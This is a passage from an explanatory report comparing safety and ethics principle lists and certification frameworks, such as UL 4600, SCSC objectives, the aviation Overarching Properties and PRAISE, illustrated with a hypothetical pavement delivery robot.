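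**Mission definition.** A mission is a collection of tasks and wider concerns, such as the hazards in the environment. For each task, designers state what must be true before it starts and after it ends. If the grocery robot's task ends when it has "waited ten minutes for the customer", a trip where it takes the food away counts as a success, but the same trip is a failure if the task ends when "the customer has the food". Writing the condition down makes the council's mistake easier to see, but somebody still has to know which condition is right. To establish this, the white paper relies on consulting users and operators during design, and it requires the system to benefit them.

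**Checks during operation.** A runtime monitor compares the system's behaviour with its requirements as it runs. If they differ, the monitor can log the failure, alert somebody or trigger a response, such as enforcing a speed limit. The full paper also calls for a system to check that its internal model of its surroundings is still correct. This would help the grocery robot if workmen had dug a trench since it got its map. But a monitor checks only what engineers have specified, so at the dropped kerb, a monitor for the rule "stop when anything is within half a metre" would detect no fault.

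**Traceability** means keeping records that let an engineer start from the requirement for a 90-centimetre passage and find the related design decision, the test that checks it and the part of the finished robot that implements it. Luckcuck and colleagues consider this crucial for organisations that have to justify using an autonomous system. Tracing can reveal untested requirements, but it cannot show whether any requirements were left out.

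### Ethical hazards and BS 8611

For ethical hazards, the white paper draws on BS 8611, a 2016 British guide to the ethical design of robots. Under the guide, designers identify the hazards, then assess the risk of each from how often people encounter it and how severe the exposure is. They need to start early because some hazards are hard to remove later. For example, bias hidden in training data becomes part of how the system makes decisions.

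Luckcuck and colleagues list the guide's hazards in four groups, with 20 entries in all:

- **Societal:** loss of trust, deception, treating robots as human, privacy and confidentiality, lack of respect for cultural diversity, robot addiction, and employment.
- **Application:** misuse, unsuitable use, dehumanising users and operators, a robot's inappropriate trust in a human, and self-learning systems that exceed their remit.
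- **Commercial and financial:** legal responsibility and authority, employment again, equality of access, learning by autonomous robots, informed consent, and informed command.
- **Environmental:** environmental awareness, with one entry for robots and appliances and one for operations and applications.

These entries are more specific than the survey's principles, so they are easier to apply. "Unsuitable use" covers deliveries to people who cannot manage their steps, and "employment" covers couriers who may lose work. Nothing on the list covers a robot that traps somebody by stopping, presumably because engineers would treat that as a safety hazard. "Equality of access" seems to concern who gets the service rather than who bears its risk.

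BS 8611 recommends that developers find the relevant principles by "engaging with end users, specific stakeholders and the public", and use its general list in addition. It does not present that list as complete, and a developer who checks only the 20 entries has not followed the guide. The white paper goes further and calls for a new analysis whenever the mission, users, operators, software or hardware changes.

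### Where the experts work

Experts' omissions tend to reflect where they work. The white paper assumes that workers will bear most of the risk, often in places where operators can keep a robot behind barriers. One of its principles lets users and operators come near a robot only after somebody has demonstrated that it cannot harm them "under any circumstance, including failures". A nuclear plant could meet this by keeping people out. If a city extended the rule to pedestrians, the rule would exclude every delivery robot, because any of them can break down and trip somebody. The list would then be sufficient for pavement robots only because none could meet it.

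The seven recommendations also leave out bystanders, which is reasonable for a system in a sealed facility but a serious gap for one that operates on a pavement.

ONR's involvement in writing the paper gives it some authority on what a regulator wants to see, but it is guidance, not regulation, and is more than five years old. ONR's *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026) still sets out areas for future research in its route map for regulating and deploying AI in the civil nuclear sector, so the official view of what such a list should contain may well change.

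### Reviewing the technical literature

The working group behind IEEE 7009, the standard on fail-safe design, used published literature as one of its methods. Wallace, the group's chair, has released the resulting evidence base, which is a list of 505 sources with links. He sorts them with a scheme adapted from evidence-based healthcare:

| Type of source | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Systematic reviews and similar syntheses | 365 | 72% |
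| Empirical studies | 70 | 14% |
| Standards | 44 | 9% |
| Summaries | 20 | 4% |
| Operational information | 6 | 1% |

The sources come mainly from a collection about five times as large, which engineers first built to inform decisions in industry. For the fail-safe standard, the group searched this collection with 40 terms, many of them word stems such as "anomal", "fail", "harm" and "recover". People reviewed each result before adding it. Such a search is much easier to repeat and check than an expert's memory, and 505 sources are more than most committees could recall.

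The search terms mostly concern faults, detection and recovery. They include "ethi" but no term for privacy, fairness, disability or pedestrians. These omissions may matter less than they appear to, because Wallace explains that the terms were only a starting point, and "safe" alone must match many papers.

More fundamentally, a literature review can find only what researchers have already studied and published. A systematic review comes later still, since it needs earlier studies to summarise. Mark Chaney's collision with a robot in its "fail-safe state" happened 14 months after IEEE published the standard, and nobody could have found it in the literature beforehand. Disabled pedestrians could probably have predicted something like it. The method is therefore likely to cover worn sensors well, since engineers have studied them for decades, and to cover new ways for people and robots to get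 in each other's way poorly.

It is also hard to tell how much the sources influenced the standard. IEEE authorised the project in 2017, but the first numbered version of the evidence base dates from December 2022. It had 263 sources and helped the group review drafts. The last version before the ballot had 322. Wallace later merged in sources for the follow-on project, 7009.1, and added some that the group already had but had not listed. He warns that a source's inclusion does not mean it contributed to the standard.

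Each entry in the evidence base gives the source's year, title and link, and shows when and for which project it was added. Entries do not give the requirement that the source supports, so a reader cannot use them to trace a requirement in the standard back to the research behind it. Luckcuck and colleagues recommend this kind of link for autonomous systems themselves. The evidence base is a very good reading list, but it contains no argument that the standard's requirements are complete.

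### Objectives from theory, corrected by practice

The Safety-Critical Systems Club (SCSC) is a professional network of engineers, academics and regulators. Its *Safety of AI / Autonomous Systems Working Group* says existing practice does not deal adequately with autonomous systems, which can introduce "many new paths to accidents". In response, the group has listed objectives that a developer should meet and show evidence for.

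The first edition, SCSC's *Safety Assurance Objectives for Autonomous Systems* (2019), was a small set that the group had derived from theory and not yet tried in practice. The third, SCSC (2022), has 44 objectives. The fourth, SCSC's *Safety Assurance Objectives for Autonomous Systems V4* (2024), is the latest found and keeps the same scope. Safety guidance from the University of York still recommends the third, so users should check which edition they have.

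To derive the objectives, the group considered an autonomous system at three levels. The lowest is a single computation, such as a neural network that finds pedestrians in an image. The next is the surrounding architecture, which should tolerate the computation's mistakes. The highest is the whole platform and its effects on the world. At each level the group wrote objectives for several viewpoints, 12 in all, including training data, hardware, people and the environment. It also compared its framework with existing ones and used the heading "not addressed" to collect anything that did not fit, to see whether it mattered.

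Practical use has changed the list slightly. After several projects had used the second edition, the group reworded one objective about safe behaviour, which allowed it to delete the next one. The group still acknowledges in the third edition that the objectives have "a much stronger justification from theoretical basis than from a practical one".

One of the objectives, "Safety-related demands on people interacting with the platform are reasonable," directly addresses the dropped-kerb fault. The grocery robot's stop is safe only if the wheelchair user can move away, but to do so she would have to move into traffic. SCSC explains that developers cannot make a system safe by asking people to do unreasonable things, and that the people to consider include bystanders. None of the five convergent principles or the white paper's seven recommendations is as precise.

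Developers must keep every objective on the list, but they may put less effort into meeting it when a component seems less critical. In SCSC's illustrative scheme, one objective is that training data capture the behaviour the designers want. At the basic level, developers check typical samples. They are required to check outliers and "rare but important" events only at the very high level. The basic level can apply to a component monitored by a more reliable one, and the grocery robot's distance sensor backs up its vision system in this way. Its maker could therefore argue for the basic level and never check whether the training images include a guide dog.

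### What the comparisons left out

The third edition compares its objectives with several other lists, including the European Union's Assessment List for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence, a questionnaire that organisations use to assess their own systems. The group found no objective that directly matched the EU list's question about how developers define fairness. It matched questions about privacy only to objectives on security and monitoring, and ruled questions about jobs, democracy and ethics boards out of scope. It concluded that the comparison revealed no significant shortcomings.

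That conclusion is fair for a list about safety, but it depends on the scope, because the group did not count omissions outside the scope as shortcomings. A city that approved the grocery fleet on these objectives alone could still accept a 45-fold difference in risk between districts. Comparing lists with one another, like counting agreement among them, can also miss something that every list omits.

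According to SCSC's *Safety Assurance Objectives for Autonomous Systems* (2024), the group removed the comparisons from later editions because it now has confidence in the objectives. It keeps the comparisons in a separate document and still reviews new standards informally. The change shortens the main document but makes it harder for a new reader to see what the list leaves out.

### Long prompt lists in UL 4600

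UL 4600, a standard from the American safety organisation UL, gives developers long lists of prompts rather than a short set of principles. Developers use the prompts to check what they may need to address in the safety case they write for an autonomous vehicle. The first edition, UL's *Standard for Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2020), had extensive prompts for cars and other light road vehicles. The current edition, the third, is 291 pages long. It came out in March 2023 and added trucks, according to UL Standards & Engagement's *Autonomous Trucking Incorporated Into Third Edition of UL 4600* (2023).

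Prompts can catch things that general wording misses. When SCSC compared its objectives with a 2019 draft of UL 4600, it noted that the draft explicitly mentions animals. SCSC's own objective is for developers to identify and understand the relevant elements of the environment. That covers guide dogs, but only if somebody thinks of them, and an engineer who reads the word "animals" is more likely to do so.

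UL's *Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2023) also defines the system broadly, requiring developers to assess any infrastructure, services and support processes that materially affect safety. For the grocery robot, this would include the remote operators and how quickly they answer a call. The standard doesn't cover human supervision of driving. For information security, it requires a plan and includes some prompts specific to autonomous vehicles, but leaves out further detail.

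Of these lists, UL 4600 is the most explicit that it may be incomplete. UL describes its requirements as "necessary, but possibly not sufficient" for an acceptable safety case and its prompt lists as non-exhaustive. It expects design teams to add whatever is relevant to their own system and its operational design domain. The teams, who know the system best but also want it approved, must therefore justify line 4 of the five-line safety case, the claim that nothing is missing.

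Long lists have two weaknesses. A team that has worked through 291 pages may think it has finished, regardless of the scope statement. The prompts also reflect the systems their writers had in mind. In 2020 UL did not specifically try to provide extensive prompts for anything except light road vehicles, so the maker of a pavement robot would probably have to write many of its own. Developers can also combine standards. *Developing Safety Case for Automated Driving following UL 4600 & ISO 5083* (2026) does this because two older car safety standards are insufficient for highly automated vehicles.

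### Concerns that each list names

The table below compares the lists by their main entries: the survey's 11 principles, the white paper's seven recommendations, the 20 hazards in BS 8611 and SCSC's 44 objectives. For UL 4600, it uses the 2023 scope and the section topics that SCSC took from the 2019 draft. "Partly" means a list includes only a related or narrower concern. "No" means the concern is missing from the entries compared, though the detailed text may still mention it. For instance, the white paper's seven recommendations do not mention privacy, but its full principles forbid monitoring that turns into surveillance. The table omits the IEEE 7009 evidence base, which lists publications rather than principles.

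The engineering lists are strongest on failures and checks, while the survey and BS 8611 are stronger on privacy, responsibility and the environment. Each concern has a "yes" for at least one list, so a developer who pooled the lists would improve coverage considerably. But the concerns come from the lists themselves, so the table cannot show a concern that is missing from all of them. For example, none of the lists specifically includes how a fleet's injuries are distributed across districts, so the table has no row for it.

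| Concern | Jobin survey | Luckcuck and colleagues | BS 8611 (2016) | SCSC | UL 4600 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transparency | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes | No |
| Safe behaviour after a failure | No | Partly | No | Yes | Yes |
| Verification | No | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Physical hardware | No | Yes | No | Partly | Partly |
| Clearly defined tasks | No | Yes | Partly | Yes | Partly |
| Checks during operation | No | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
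| Traceable requirements | No | Yes | No | Partly | Partly |
| Bystanders | No | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Misuse or attack | No | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Privacy | Yes | No | Yes | Partly | No |
| Fairness | Yes | Partly | Partly | Partly | No |
| Effects on jobs | No | Partly | Yes | No | No |
| Environmental harm | Yes | Partly | Yes | Partly | No |
| Responsibility | Yes | No | Yes | No | No |

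## Has any short set been shown to be sufficient for approving a system?

UL's engineers explicitly deny that their standard for autonomous vehicles is sufficient, and most other lists of principles make no claim either way. The clearest attempt at a short, sufficient set comes from aviation. *Understanding the Overarching Properties* (Holloway, 2019) explains three properties that a working group of regulators, researchers and companies devised as a sufficient set. Sufficient here means that approving a product for use on an aircraft is appropriate if the applicant can show that it has all three. Nobody has shown that the set is sufficient, and Holloway, a NASA research engineer, writes that its sufficiency is an assumption.

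### Intent, Correctness and Innocuity

Slightly reworded, the three Overarching Properties are:

- **Intent:** the written record of what the product should do is correct and complete with respect to the behaviour its stakeholders desire.
- **Correctness:** the product is correct with respect to that record, under foreseeable operating conditions.
- **Innocuity:** any part of the product that the record does not call for has no unacceptable impact.

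The definitions matter as much as the statements. "Desired behaviour" means the needs and constraints stakeholders express, and always includes those from regulations and the safety assessment. The safety assessment is the systematic search for ways the product could fail dangerously and the work of showing that it is safe enough. An impact is "unacceptable" if it compromises that assessment. "Foreseeable operating conditions" are all known conditions, normal and abnormal, inside and around the product.

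The group avoided familiar words such as "requirements" and "validation" because people tend to ignore the written definition of a word they think they know. The names it chose are only labels, and Holloway remarks that the personal names Angie, Deanna and Trish would have done as well.

The grocery robot could fail on any of the three. It lacks Intent if its record specifies a passage 90 centimetres wide when the stakeholders asked for a wider one. It lacks Correctness if the record requires it to stop within 1.5 metres but it needs almost 2 metres on a steep, gritty pavement. Although its designers intended it for dry weather, a shower halfway through a trip is a known abnormal condition, so the robot also has to do whatever the record prescribes for rain.

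For Innocuity, suppose the maker reused software from a warehouse robot. The software includes a mode for following workers at 10 mph, which no delivery needs. The maker may leave the mode in if nothing it could do would compromise the safety assessment. Holloway gives two reasons for having this property: makers reuse software in this way, and design decisions create requirements of their own, which can introduce new dangers.

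A product can have one property without the others. For example, a robot that perfectly follows a bad specification has Correctness without Intent. Developers can demonstrate the properties in any order, and only the finished product has to have them. However, Holloway warns that an applicant who leaves all the evidence until the end will almost certainly finish much later and at much higher cost.

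These properties are more demanding than transparency, fail-safe design and verifiability. The improved grocery robot had all three and still trapped a wheelchair user by stopping on a dropped kerb. If its stakeholders wanted pedestrians to be able to pass, a record that allowed the robot to stop there was incomplete, and the robot lacked Intent.

### From criteria to arguments

The work began in December 2015 at an invitation-only workshop run by the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the American aviation regulator. The aim was to generalise aviation's existing objectives for software, hardware and combined systems into a small set. When the FAA presented the result to the public in Texas in September 2016, reactions ranged from very angry to eager to start, according to Holloway. *From Skepticism to Understanding* (Daw and Holloway, 2025) dates the workshop to December 2005, but this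 is a misprint. The follow-up meetings took place in April and July 2016, and the timeline in *The Overarching Properties & Overarching Properties Related Arguments Part 1* (Holloway, 2022) gives 2015.

The group spent most of the next two years trying to write criteria for deciding whether a product has the properties. It tried criteria for the product itself and for the applicant's development process. By the summer of 2018, case studies run by RESSAC, a European research project, had exposed deficiencies in both approaches. The group therefore published the properties without criteria in 2019 and turned to explicit arguments, in which an applicant explains why it believes the product has the properties.

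Daw, Beecher and colleagues point out in *Overarching Properties as means of compliance* (2021) that an existing standard contains an implicit argument, which experts have already evaluated and accepted. Certifiers using such a standard only check that the applicant has met its objectives. With the Overarching Properties, they also have to judge the argument.

Writing the argument down can expose an assumption that a checklist would leave unstated. In one example that Daw and colleagues reproduce, the conclusion is that two subsystems both possess Innocuity. The argument has an obvious premise for each subsystem and a third premise that the subsystems are independent. On the grocery robot, a remote-control link that sometimes delays commands might be harmless on its own, and so might an automatic lid. With both, a delayed command could open the lid into the face of a child who wasn't there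 when the operator sent it.

Wasson and Holloway's *An Introduction to Constructing and Assessing Overarching Properties Related Arguments (OPRAs)* (2022) is a guide to writing and judging these arguments. They stress that applicants and regulators can use an argument to negotiate an agreement. In the procedure that Daw and colleagues propose, the applicant submits a planned argument and the regulator replies with rebuttals until they agree. They then repeat the process with the final argument and its evidence.

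This flexibility lets each applicant bring a different argument in a different format, and regulators worried that this would overwhelm them. Daw and colleagues suggest creating a library of approved argument patterns and using the properties only for the parts of a system that existing standards handle badly. In 2021 they hoped that the FAA would eventually recognise the properties as an official way to comply with its rules. In July 2026, *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System* (Paul, Prince and colleagues) still described the FAA and NASA as considering the properties.

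### The perfect oracle

Holloway explains the logic of the properties with a thought experiment about a world exactly like ours except that it has an oracle called Quinn, who is never wrong about whether a statement is true. If Quinn says that some landing software is suitable for an aircraft, a regulator can approve it without knowing who wrote it, how they tested it or which regulations apply.

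Now suppose that Quinn refuses to answer that question directly. The regulator must instead ask separately whether the software has Intent, Correctness and Innocuity, and Quinn promises that three yeses are enough for approval. Given three yeses, the regulator can approve the software with complete confidence, even without knowing what the three words mean. If any answer is no, the software may still be suitable, but the regulator should not approve it without more information.

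In his 2022 slides, Holloway turns this into two separate statements for Quinn to confirm:

1. A system that possesses three specific properties is safe enough to approve.
2. Our system possesses those three properties.

Statement 1 is about whether the properties are sufficient for approval, and statement 2 is about whether a product has them. Quinn does not exist, so somebody has to supply evidence for each statement. A thousand hours of flight tests might support statement 2 but would not support statement 1. Holloway thinks readers who forget this distinction will confuse questions about what the properties mean with questions about how to evaluate a product.

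The thought experiment shows only what would follow if the set were sufficient, because in the story Quinn promises that it is. Holloway cites the informal argument in his chapter on Quinn as "suggestive" that the real set is sufficient, which seems to be a mistake. The regulator in the story is confident because of the promise, and would be just as confident if Quinn had promised that any software with a blue logo was safe.

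### The challenge to produce a counterexample

Holloway acknowledges that nobody has conclusively shown that the set is sufficient. As evidence that it is, he cites a number of "incomplete, but promising" attempts to formalise an argument, and a challenge that nobody had met by July 2019. Since the public workshop in 2016, the group has invited doubters to think of a product that has all three properties but also has flaws that should prevent its approval. Daw and Holloway's 2025 paper, which answers five misconceptions about the properties, reports neither a counterexample nor a proof that none exists.

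Holloway accepts that the lack of a counterexample is not proof, but he considers it suggestive and compares it to the way scientists evaluate most hypotheses. How suggestive it is depends on whether a counterexample was ever possible. Suppose that a product has a flaw that should prevent its approval. The product must then violate some legitimate need or constraint, which can be called N. If "desired behaviour" includes every legitimate need, there are two possibilities:

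- N is missing from the written record. The record is then incomplete, and the product lacks Intent.
- N is in the record. The product then breaks its own record, so it lacks Correctness, at least if the flaw appears in foreseeable conditions.

Either way, the product lacks at least one of the three properties, so it cannot be a counterexample. On this broad reading, the set is sufficient almost by definition. The derivation does not use innocuity, because "do no harm" is itself a constraint that the record should contain. Innocuity would therefore be redundant as a condition for approval, although engineers may still find it a useful reminder to check leftover software.

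Daw and Holloway argue that robustness, meaning that a system copes with disturbed or unusual inputs, is not sufficient for approval and is not an Overarching Property. They advise developers to write the robustness they need into the requirements, which makes it part of Intent, and then test for it as part of Correctness. A city could do the same with IEEE's transparency levels or any principle proposed later, so the set of three would never need a fourth property.

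The broad reading leaves one gap, because the definition of foreseeable conditions excludes whatever developers and regulators do not know about. Suppose a manufacturer starts selling a mobility scooter made of a material that the grocery robot's sensors cannot detect. If neither the robot's maker nor the regulator could have known about the material, the robot could have all three properties and still run into the scooter. The robot would be dangerous even though the regulator could be excused for approving it, since no regulator can refuse approval for an unknown reason. The gap matters more for autonomous systems than for most aircraft parts, because people want autonomous systems partly for situations that nobody has anticipated.

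### Needs that nobody expressed

The text of the definition supports a narrower reading, in which desired behaviour includes only the needs that stakeholders have expressed and those that come from regulations and the safety assessment. Under this reading, the claim that the principles are sufficient is substantial and could be false.

The council's food deliveries look like a counterexample on this reading. The maker accurately records the contract's definition of a delivery, and the robot always meets it. If the safety assessment covers only injuries, nothing in the robot compromises that assessment. The robot has Intent, Correctness and Innocuity, but it still takes food away from people who cannot manage their front steps.

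The properties come with two assumptions, which an applicant has to state but does not have to justify. The first is that stakeholders have the knowledge to express the behaviour they desire. A defender can reply that the case violates this assumption, because the council did not know that some customers could not reach the pavement. The assumption removes such cases from the context K in the definition of sufficiency.

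This makes the unmet challenge weak evidence. Anyone who proposes a counterexample can be told either that the product lacks Intent or that its stakeholders did not know what they needed. A scientific hypothesis gains support by passing tests it could have failed, and it is hard to say what product would have counted against this one.

The assumption is more reasonable in aviation than for delivery robots. Holloway explains that the aviation industry has long inferred competence from people's success in following its guidelines and regulations. Airlines and aircraft makers have also had decades to learn what they need from a landing system. Most councils have never bought a delivery robot, and the people who have to walk round one may have no say in its design. If experience proved the assumption wrong, Holloway would turn it into a constraint that applicants would have to justify. A city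 that adapted the properties for robots should probably require that justification from the start.

### Hazards that the safety assessment misses

The second assumption is that the Overarching Properties do not cover the performance of the safety assessment. This matters because two of the properties depend on the assessment's results, so a system can possess both even if the assessment missed a hazard. Suppose the team assessing the grocery robot never considers that a blind pedestrian might fall over it when it has stopped. The need to prevent such falls will then be missing from the desired behaviour, unless a stakeholder or a regulation supplies it, so the record can be complete without it. The falls do not compromise an assessment that never considered them, so the robot can possess Innocuity too.

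The Overarching Properties offer some protection by requiring a record of the assessment and requiring the assessment to address all of the implementation. But a team can examine every component of the robot and still miss what happens when a white cane passes over the top of it. Holloway's definition also calls for a "systematic identification" of failure conditions, so a defender could say that a careless search does not count as a safety assessment. As before, the set then remains sufficient because applying the list badly disqualifies the product. The certifier must still show that the assessment found every important hazard, which is line 4 of the grocery robot's five-line safety case.

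The assessment's scope is also narrower than it looks. Holloway's group adopted the aviation definition of a failure condition, which covers only conditions that affect "the aircraft and/or its occupants". Applied literally to the grocery robot, it would cover the robot and its groceries but not the people nearby. Daw and Holloway list this definition among the few parts of the framework that are specific to aviation, and they consider it easy to adapt. The wording is easy to change, but someone has to decide whom the new definition should cover, and the properties include no guidance on that.

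A set that is sufficient by definition can still be useful. Wasson and Holloway call the properties an "organizing principle" for all the reasoning and evidence behind an approval, and the properties work well for that. A developer can use them to check whether the specification is right, whether the product meets it and whether anything extra could do harm. But on the broad reading, they do not make it much easier to decide whether to approve a system. To establish Intent, a city has to find out everything that people legitimately need from the robot, and it wanted a list of principles mostly to help with that.

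### Aviation's track record

Holloway's most practical reply is that nobody has shown aviation's current standards to be sufficient in the abstract either, but they have worked very well for a long time. He suggests that the Overarching Properties may need to be sufficient only in the same practical sense. Wasson and Holloway add that the properties generalise what regulators and engineers already agree on after decades of practice.

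It would be a double standard to reject the properties for lacking a proof that DO-178C, the main standard for aircraft software, also lacks. But the track record comes from people applying the detailed standards, so it only partly supports a three-sentence summary. Engineers usually take DO-178C to require several layers of requirements, with specified links between them. The statement of Correctness mentions only the top layer (the record) and the bottom one (the finished product). A separate constraint requires applicants who use layers in between to define how they will show that each is correct, but it does not prescribe a method.

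The record applies best when an applicant uses an existing standard to demonstrate the properties, which Holloway recommends as an easy way to try them for the first time. Supporters most want to use the properties for new technology, where the record applies least. Delivery robots on pavements also have no equivalent of aviation's decades of accident investigation and certification.

Holloway thinks people will find any remaining insufficiencies only by applying the properties in the real world, or in something close to it. If so, certifiers will need to watch for approved products that turn out to be unsuitable, and record whether each one actually had the properties. Otherwise they could blame every failure on a lack of Intent after the fact and never learn anything about the set.

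### The 4+1 principles

Richard Hawkins, Ibrahim Habli and Tim Kelly of the University of York drew a similar list from the same kind of practice. In *The Principles of Software Safety Assurance* (2013), they proposed four principles for software safety and a fifth that applies to the other four. They call the set "4+1". The table gives shortened versions.

| Principle | Closest Overarching Property | Main difference |
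|---|---|---|
| 1. Define software safety requirements that address the software's contribution to system hazards | Intent | Intent covers every desired behaviour, not only safety |
| 2. Preserve the intent of those requirements as engineers break them down into more detailed ones | Correctness | The Overarching Properties leave the intermediate steps to a constraint |
| 3. Satisfy the requirements | Correctness | Correctness covers all recorded behaviour, not only safety requirements |
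| 4. Identify and mitigate hazardous behaviour of the software | Innocuity | Innocuity concerns only what the record does not require |
| +1. Match the confidence in the other four to the software's contribution to risk | None | The Overarching Properties deal with this through assurance levels |

The resemblance between the two sets is reassuring about their coverage, but it is weak evidence that they are sufficient. Both groups worked from established safety practice, so they could easily share its omissions. The York principles also support a narrower claim, because they address only software hazards. Wasted food is not a software hazard, so a robot could satisfy all five principles and still take food away from housebound customers.

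Principle 2 is useful because a requirement can lose its meaning as it is made more detailed. "Do not trap pedestrians" might become "do not block the pavement", then "stay within half a metre of the wall". Each step looks reasonable, but a robot that meets the last requirement can still stop in front of a gate and trap the person behind it.

The "+1" concerns possession, meaning whether a product actually meets its principles. Nobody can be certain of this for a real product, so certifiers need to know how much evidence to ask for. A mistake in the software that decides when the grocery robot crosses a road could kill someone, while a mistake in the software that plays its greeting would probably just be annoying. Requiring the same evidence for both would be wasteful.

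Doubts about individual properties also add up. If a certifier is 95% confident that a product possesses each of the three Overarching Properties, the probability that it possesses all three could be as low as 85%, because the three 5% chances of error might not overlap. Any doubt about whether the three properties are sufficient for approval adds to this uncertainty.

In aviation, design assurance levels largely serve the purpose of the "+1". Level A is for functions whose failure would be catastrophic, and level D is for those whose failure would have only minor effects. The Overarching Properties require applicants to assign these levels, but they explicitly tie only the evidence for Intent to the level. Holloway expects the evidence for the other two properties to depend on the level too, and he has an amendment ready in case it does not. The York version is clearer because it applies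 to every principle from the start.

### A battery monitor that was only shown to be harmless

Daw and Holloway list 14 case studies in response to the criticism that the properties are too abstract to be practical. Six concern conventional systems, three concern software tools and five concern AI. The AI studies are the hardest test because neural networks are so difficult to verify.

The most informative of the five concerns the battery in a backup unit that keeps an aircraft's flight data recorder running for several minutes after the normal power supply is lost. Paul, Prince and colleagues (2023), in *Assurance of Machine Learning-Based Aerospace Systems*, designed a monitor for this unit with two neural networks, one to estimate how much charge the battery holds and the other how far it has deteriorated. They trained the networks on public data about lithium-ion batteries. Good estimates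 would avoid unnecessary charging and discharging, so the battery could go longer between maintenance visits.

According to Daw and Holloway, the engineers established Innocuity for the part that estimates the battery's health, but could not fully demonstrate Intent or Correctness because of doubts about whether the data were representative. Unrepresentative data can affect both properties. Training data partly define the intended behaviour, so if they leave out some flight conditions, that definition is incomplete. If the test data leave out the same conditions, good test results will not show that the network works in them.

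Under Quinn's rule, a regulator should not approve the monitor without more information. Innocuity alone is not worth much, because a box that did nothing would also have it. Daw and Holloway treat the result as a success for the framework, since the framework identified exactly what was missing. That is fair, but they tested only whether the monitor had the three properties, not whether a monitor with all three would deserve approval.

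Paul and colleagues describe the work more favourably in their 2026 report, writing that the battery study demonstrated the viability of their approach, with arguments that "sufficiently considered all safety risks". The two accounts may be compatible, since an argument can have the right premises even when engineers lack the evidence to show that one is true. But a reader who saw only the 2026 description could easily conclude that the monitor had passed.

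### Neural networks with more at stake

Späth, Varchev and colleagues (2025), in *Arguing machine learning assurance for certification*, applied the properties to three publicly available machine-learning systems for aviation. They found some common ground between the three arguments, but the strategies differed with the technology and its use. Daw and Holloway summarise the differences:

- For a system that guides landings by camera, the argument relied on the quality of the training data, on measures of performance and on detecting images unlike those in the training data.
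- For a collision avoidance system, engineers had trained a network to imitate a table of manoeuvres that others had already validated. They could therefore combine formal proof with a safety net that operates in flight.
- For an engine monitor that combines machine learning with physics and uses digital twins (computer models of particular engines), the evidence came from the model's behaviour and from transfer learning, in which developers adapt a model trained on one task to another.

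Intent is probably easiest to argue for the collision avoidance system, because the validated table already specifies what the network should do. A pedestrian detector on a delivery robot is more like the landing system, since nobody has a table of every person it might encounter. The three studies are good evidence that engineers can use the same properties to organise very different arguments. They don't directly test whether the properties are sufficient, which would require searching for a product that has all three and is still unfit to fly.

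In their 2026 report, Paul and colleagues tried a harder case, a hypothetical system that keeps an aircraft on the centre line of the runway after touchdown. They assigned it level A. Cameras on the nose and both wings each feed a neural network, which works out how far the aircraft has strayed and the angle it is pointing. The flight management system uses the results to steer.

Innocuity was the hardest property to argue for because it concerns the parts of a product that are not needed to meet its recorded requirements. Engineers cannot always divide a neural network into parts and trace each one to a requirement, so Paul and colleagues looked for dangerous behaviour instead of unneeded parts. Under their argument, engineers must identify and mitigate every way the network could contribute to an unacceptable impact. Even an ordinary mistake by the network counts as a failure if it could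 endanger the aircraft.

A network cannot always detect its own errors, so other parts of the system have to mitigate some of them. In the runway example, the flight management system announces a failure if the three networks' results disagree for ten consecutive cycles. Paul and colleagues offer this check only as a simple illustration. It would not help if all three networks had learned the same error, such as following a line of fresh tar instead of the painted centre line, because their results would agree.

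The argument's conclusion is that no part of the network can cause an unacceptable impact. This follows only if the list of failure conditions is complete, and Paul and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that completeness is hard to prove for non-deterministic systems in real environments. They also leave open how to test whether a dataset is representative when operating conditions are complex, and how to detect a network's failures while it is running.

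## Which ethical principles does a safety argument leave out?

A safety case for the grocery fleet could show that its robots rarely hurt anyone, but it would not have to consider couriers who lose their work, or whether a few streets bear most of the remaining risk. Porter, Habli and colleagues (2022), in *A Principles-Based Ethics Assurance Argument Pattern for AI and Autonomous Systems*, extend the assurance case to concerns like these. The top claim of their PRAISE template is that using a system for its intended purpose, in its intended context, will be ethically acceptable. Avoiding harm is one of several ethical concerns that this claim covers.

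Their definition of "ethically acceptable" comes from social contract theory, mainly the work of the philosophers John Rawls and T. M. Scanlon. Using a system is acceptable if nobody it affects could reasonably reject the decision to deploy it. The objection has to be reasonable because anyone can object to anything. A reasonable objector wants terms that other people with the same aim could also accept, rather than just an advantage. A taxi firm's objection would be unreasonable if the firm wanted to keep out every competitor, but a resident might well have a reasonable objection to living with the noise of a service they couldn't use.

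### Four principles from medicine

PRAISE uses four principles that Tom Beauchamp and James Childress made famous in their 1979 textbook on biomedical ethics. Adapted to autonomous systems, they are:

- **Beneficence:** using the system benefits the people it affects.
- **Non-maleficence:** using it does not cause them unjustified harm.
- **Respect for human autonomy:** they can still live and act according to their own reasons and motives.
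- **Justice:** the benefits, the remaining risks and the limits on people's autonomy fall on them equitably.

In medicine, the principle of autonomy mainly protects patients from paternalistic doctors, while in PRAISE it protects people from losing control to machines and the companies that make them.

Porter and colleagues chose these four principles partly because most of the values in published AI guidelines fit under them. For example, privacy and security fit under non-maleficence, and consent and dignity fit under autonomy. Porter and colleagues also hope that engineers will find the principles usable, since doctors and nurses already do. The fit with existing guidelines is evidence of coverage, but this evidence has the same weakness as any count of published lists.

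Porter and colleagues call the principles a "credible" and "promising" contribution, but do not claim that they are sufficient, or even necessary, for ethical outcomes. They answer critics who doubt that principles should govern hard cases by stressing that people still have to use judgement. In the template, a separate module contains the argument that the principles are a plausible basis for judging a system, and the other modules contain the argument that a particular system satisfies them. "Plausible" is a much weaker claim than "sufficient", but few lists of principles come with any argument for the choice.

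### Why justice comes first and transparency plays a supporting role

Only the justice argument directly supports the top claim. The arguments about benefit, harm and autonomy each produce a table of who gains or loses what, and the justice argument uses all three. This order follows from the definition of acceptability. Someone deciding whether they could reasonably reject a robo-taxi service needs to know what they would gain, what they would risk and how their position would compare with other people's, which a total for the whole city would not show.

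Transparency is the "+1" because it matters only when it helps people to act on the other four principles. It can also work against them, for example if a developer buries an awkward fact in a mass of documents or uses information about passengers to manipulate them. Under PRAISE, useful information should therefore be true, relevant, clear and of the right amount, a standard taken from the philosopher Paul Grice's rules for cooperative conversation. This information covers both how the machine works and the decisions people made while building and assessing it.

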